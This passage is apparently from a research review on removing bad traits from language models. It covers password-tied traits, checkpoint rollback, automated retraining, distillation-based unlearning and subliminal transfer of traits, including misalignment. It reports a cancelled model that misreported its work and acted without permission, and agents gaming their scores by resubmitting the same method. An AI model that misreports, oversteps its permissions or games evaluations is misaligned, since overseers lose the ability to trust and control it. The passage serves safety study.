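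The clean group has to be selected strictly, because putting bad examples in it made the trait leak much more, while leaving clean examples out did little harm. The trained model could still show the trait when a prompt asked for it. The team could weaken this response or tie it largely to a password, which a company could strip from users' messages. But the trait is still in the model, and someone who has the weights can bring it out by typing the password or fine-tuning the model.

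O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious version of inoculation prompting in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-weight model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only when the token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice about 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Standard inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and better preserved harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. The new method also didn't work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to the training prompt still triggered the bad behaviour.

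### Choosing what to name

An inoculated model can still learn the narrow behaviour, depending partly on what the developer's instruction describes. Tan's models wrote insecure code even without the instruction, because it described malice rather than bad code. Wichers's team reduced cheating with an instruction that described the cheating, and O'Brien's instruction did the same for harmful advice. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

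The description doesn't have to be complete. Tan and colleagues prevented a hidden trigger from working by mentioning "an unusual token" in the instruction, without naming it. But they had to know that the behaviour depended on a trigger, since instructions that mentioned only evil or unusual behaviour helped much less.

It is also easy to name the wrong trait, because suppressing a bad habit may not produce the good one meant to replace it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model disagreed with users in 16% of the cases where it should have. Steering it against sycophancy raised this to only 20%. Steering it with a direction based on examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but also raised unjustified disagreement from 1% to 5%.

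Wichers and colleagues list other limits. In two of their settings, longer training seemed to weaken the protection, possibly because the model began to interpret the instruction differently. Two of the six models they tested also became more likely to misbehave when asked to. The most basic limit is that the developer must know about the bad behaviour before training. Their way of choosing an instruction also requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs, which is practical for hard-coded answers but much harder for deception that the developer's tests don't detect.

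## Retraining from an earlier version or from good outputs

A developer who discovers a fault only after training can discard the training that caused it and restart from an earlier version of the model. This is the coarsest kind of separation, because it discards whole stages of training, including everything useful the model learned in them.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. The final weights are equal to those of any checkpoint plus every update since:

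θ(final) = θ(checkpoint) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

Restoring the checkpoint removes all of these updates, so no attack on the restored model can recover what the model learned from them. Unlearning methods can't guarantee this.

Subtracting only the update that caused the fault doesn't work as well, because training calculated the later updates for a model that already contained it. Suppose a bad update raises a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, and later training lowers it to 0.3, the value that works best. Subtracting the bad update's 0.4 from this gives −0.1, but a model that had never received the bad update would have ended at 0.3.

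A rollback only helps if the developer then trains the model differently, since the same data and rewards would probably produce the same fault. The right checkpoint depends on what the developer wants to remove. If a model learned to deceive during reinforcement learning, the checkpoint saved just before that stage won't have the habit, but it will still contain any virology knowledge from pretraining.

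### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

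Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

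Both faults are dispositions, and OpenAI could still go back to the model's pretrained base and repeat only the later stages of training. But the reported tests compared two complete models, so they don't show which stage made the new one worse. The cause could be a change in the rewards or the data, or a greater ability to act on existing tendencies. If OpenAI retrained the same base differently and the faults disappeared, that would be good evidence that they came from the later training, but not that they were in a separate part of the weights.

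Jain's account also gives a reason to doubt that the safe and harmful parts were separate. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A model rewarded in training for finishing difficult tasks might learn to keep going both when a program crashes and when it lacks permission. Discarding that training would remove the persistence along with the overreach, and the developer would then have to teach the model when to persist and when to stop.

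### Training known failures away

A rollback sets a developer back less if they can quickly train good behaviour into the earlier version. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could train models out of ten familiar faults. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an earlier system that automatically reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both projects came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

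For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one small open model with between 2 and 7 billion weights. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

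gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of the gap to 1. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any of them. The table shows the best result for each fault.

| Fault | Gap closed |
|---|---|
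| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault, the retrained models did better in almost every case. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

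The rules banned training on answers from a stronger model, and about three quarters of the proposed methods used the model's own answers. This means the small models could already produce enough good answers to learn from. Training made those answers more common, which is easier than teaching a new ability and fits the idea that a model's disposition can change while its knowledge stays the same.

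The retraining had side effects. The agents had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but it used only 200 to 300 questions per subject, so according to Chen and colleagues it could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that almost eliminated reward hacking also lowered the model's school mathematics score by 10 points. A larger test might have rejected some of the ten methods.

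### Retraining an early version of Claude

The experiment closest to a rollback used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on examples of good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, had to correct all ten faults at once by choosing new training data. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

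After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 examples, while the published training process for Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human judgements. The 65% figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many attempts scored on the same audit that guided the search.

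This suggests that a developer who returns to an early checkpoint needn't repeat all of the model's alignment training. But the method only works for faults that someone can measure, and the comparison covers ten of them, not everything that Anthropic's full training was meant to achieve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer has to repeat after a rollback to recover the model's skills. The rewards in that training may teach the model to cheat again.

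Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. An agent that tried harder to cheat could look for weaknesses in the scoring, and the model it trained might then only seem to have improved.

### A fresh student after unlearning

Going back to a checkpoint can't remove hazardous knowledge that the model learned in pretraining unless the developer goes all the way back to random weights. Distillation makes such a restart less wasteful, because the new model (the student) can learn from the old one (the teacher). At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

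Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a student would inherit knowledge that its teacher had but didn't show. They began with the best result that unlearning could hope for. One model with 100 million weights trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A second, the "oracle", trained only on the English. The researchers then fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle on text in both languages. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

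D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the oracle's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the oracle gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37.

The loss fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model behaved as if it had never read any Korean. But it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A second student, trained on the same oracle outputs but from random starting weights, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. Both students had nearly the same behaviour, so the difference must come from their starting weights. An equivalent arithmetic experiment, which kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division, had the same result.

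The earlier example of a suppressed fact shows why this happens. In the teacher model, some neurons add 6 to the score of the right answer and others subtract 7, for a total of −1. A student trained on the teacher's outputs only has to match the −1, so it will probably learn something close to −1 directly instead of learning a separate 6 and −7. An attacker can restore the teacher's knowledge by weakening the −7, but this wouldn't work on a student that has no hidden 6 to uncover.

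In practice, a developer doesn't have an oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the original models and used the resulting models as teachers. The students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

The quality of the teacher mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it should have kept and 6.8% on the arithmetic it should have lost. MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly on forbidden material, left a model with 80% and 1.3% on the same two measures. The student distilled from the RMU model was less robust than the others. Distillation can leave out abilities that are suppressed in the teacher, but the student still learns whatever remains in the teacher's outputs.

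### Adding noise instead of starting over

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights for the student are

θ(start) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN,

where N is a set of random numbers like those used to start an ordinary training run, α controls how much of the old model to replace, and β controls the size of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218.

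The student then trains on the outputs of the unlearned model, its teacher, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once. The damage is meant to destroy the hidden knowledge along with everything else, and this training is meant to restore only what the teacher's outputs contain.

More damage takes longer to repair but makes the removal more robust. To measure robustness, Lee and colleagues let an attacker retrain each model on the forbidden material and compared the results:

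robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned)) / (P(filtered) − P(unlearned)),

where P is performance on the forbidden material after the attack. Suppose the attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, a model trained on filtered data to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%. The robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, so UNDO provides three quarters of the benefit of filtering.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but for arithmetic α had to be at least about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered less than how much the old weights shrank, and setting β to zero could also work. This suggests that damaging the old structure matters more than what replaces it.

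At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch with a perfect filter, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document. But UNDO saves computation only if the developer has already trained the original model. A developer who knows in advance what to leave out would use less computation by filtering the data before training.

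The results were weaker on a real language model. When the team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP, the model became more resistant to relearning, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large company could afford to distil on much more text. Many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little cost.

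### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Lee's experiments removed abilities whose effects the teacher had stopped showing. But distillation can also pass a trait from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, who worked on Lee's project, was also a lead author of the 2025 paper that showed this, which was published in *Nature* in 2026. Cloud and his colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

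Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student, a copy of the original model that never receives the instruction about cats, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

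In the best-known example, the teacher model favored owls. After training on numbers the teacher generated, student models named owls over 60% of the time, up from about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The original team used versions of GPT-4.1 and also found the effect with code and simple mathematical reasoning.

The method can transmit misalignment as well as a harmless liking for owls. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that students acquired violent tendencies from data with no references to violence. In Betley's earlier experiment with an evil teacher, the student could have learned from numbers with bad associations. Subliminal learning is harder to prevent because removing the explicit signs of a trait from the data doesn't stop it.

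*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in the animal experiments, a student model that keeps naming owls may have acquired the teacher's preference for them or may just be primed with the concept of an owl. The misalignment result is more worrying because harmful advice is a problem whichever explanation is right.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

The original paper includes a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

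Let both models start at θ₀, and let a small amount of training move the teacher by t, to θ₀ + t. On any text, the outputs of the two models then differ by about Jt, where J is the table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

s = η Jᵀ J t,

where η is the step size. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

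s · t = η (Jt) · (Jt) = η |Jt|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever text the student trains on. If t was a step towards loving owls, s is also a step towards loving owls or has no effect on it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its liking for owls depends on w₁, and its output on number sequences is w₁ + 2w₂. Training the teacher to like owls raises its w₁ by 0.3, which also raises its output on numbers by 0.3. One training step on the teacher's numbers, with a step size of 0.1, then raises the student's w₁ by 0.03 and w₂ by 0.06. The student has trained only on numbers, but it now likes owls a little more because w₁ affects both. A model that used other weights for numbers could match the teacher's numbers without changing how much it likes owls.

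The theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point. It doesn't give the size of the effect, and it guarantees nothing when the models start from different weights.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and his co-authors found that number sequences mostly failed to transmit a trait when the teacher and student had different base models. Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer from Qwen to Llama with a million number sequences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a capability instead of a preference. Its training data came from a teacher trained to count letters, and consisted of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions that weren't about counting.

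| Source | Teacher → student | What the student showed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen → same Qwen model | Named cats 57–80% of the time | Not given |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen → Llama | Named cats a few percent of the time | 0 of 1,000 answers before training |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Qwen → OLMo | Named cats 1.7% of the time | 1.5% before training |
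| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo → Qwen | Named cats 1.2% of the time | 2.0% before training |
| *Beyond Owls* | Qwen → Nemotron | Counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time | 9.3% with an untrained teacher |

The Nemotron model could learn to count letters, since it scored 80.9% after direct training. When the student was the same Qwen model as the teacher, it did count better than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but it scored far below the teacher's 97.6%. Subliminal learning can therefore pass on part of a capability as well as a preference.

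*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* challenges the original condition most. It varied what the teacher and student had in common and found that transfer didn't require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Other research has found that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering, possibly because the prose contains subtle hints that the filter misses and any model could pick up.

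These results suggest that transfer through numbers is much stronger when the teacher and student share an origin, but that it can happen when they don't. The gap between 57–80% and a few percent is large, although each figure comes from a single training run. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different family, but this might not eliminate it.

### How fragile the effect is

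Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of how researchers usually fine-tune the student. Most experiments with open models use low-rank adapters like those in the misalignment experiments. One Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 1.0% of the time with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32, and 22.0% with rank 256. When the team trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

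The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had the same system prompt during training and testing. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the adapter at the single word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. This dependence on the prompt resembles that of the inoculated models whose bad traits returned with the training instruction. A developer who tests a student only under a new prompt could therefore miss what it has learned.

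*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found instead that transfer can occur without adapters. The original results were also stronger and more consistent on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect is therefore real but unpredictable. An attacker might find it unreliable, and a developer who wants to rule it out has to check many combinations of settings and prompts.

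### Hidden knowledge and active traits

Lee's students ended up without what was hidden in their teachers, but Cloud's students acquired something that nobody could see in the data. The starting weights partly explain the difference. Lee's most robust students started from random weights, whereas subliminal learning is strongest in students that start as copies of the teacher's base model.

The other difference is probably how much the preference or knowledge influenced the teacher's outputs. A teacher's love of owls slightly changes which numbers it writes. A model with suppressed Korean makes little use of its Korean when working in English, so its outputs contain few traces of that knowledge for a student to learn from. Data that looks equally clean in both cases can therefore carry very different amounts of information about the teacher's preferences and knowledge.

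If this is right, distillation should be better at removing knowledge that a teacher has stopped using than at removing a disposition that affects everything it writes. A deception habit that only appears after a particular trigger might be in between. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so their results don't show how well it would remove a disposition. UNDO might do worse than training a fresh student, because when α is below 1 the student keeps a scaled-down copy of the teacher's weights. The two models then partly share an origin, which makes subliminal learning stronger.

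This creates a problem for a developer who has rolled back a faulty model and wants to recover its skills by training the earlier checkpoint on the faulty model's best outputs. Filtering out any lies or unauthorised actions may not be enough, because the two models share most of their history, which is close to the setting where subliminal learning works best.

Filtering may make such data safer. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and excluding these from training mostly prevents it. A developer with a rolled-back checkpoint could exclude the positions where the faulty model and the earlier one disagree. But the faulty model's extra skill would also cause disagreements, so removing them all would remove much of what the developer wanted to recover.
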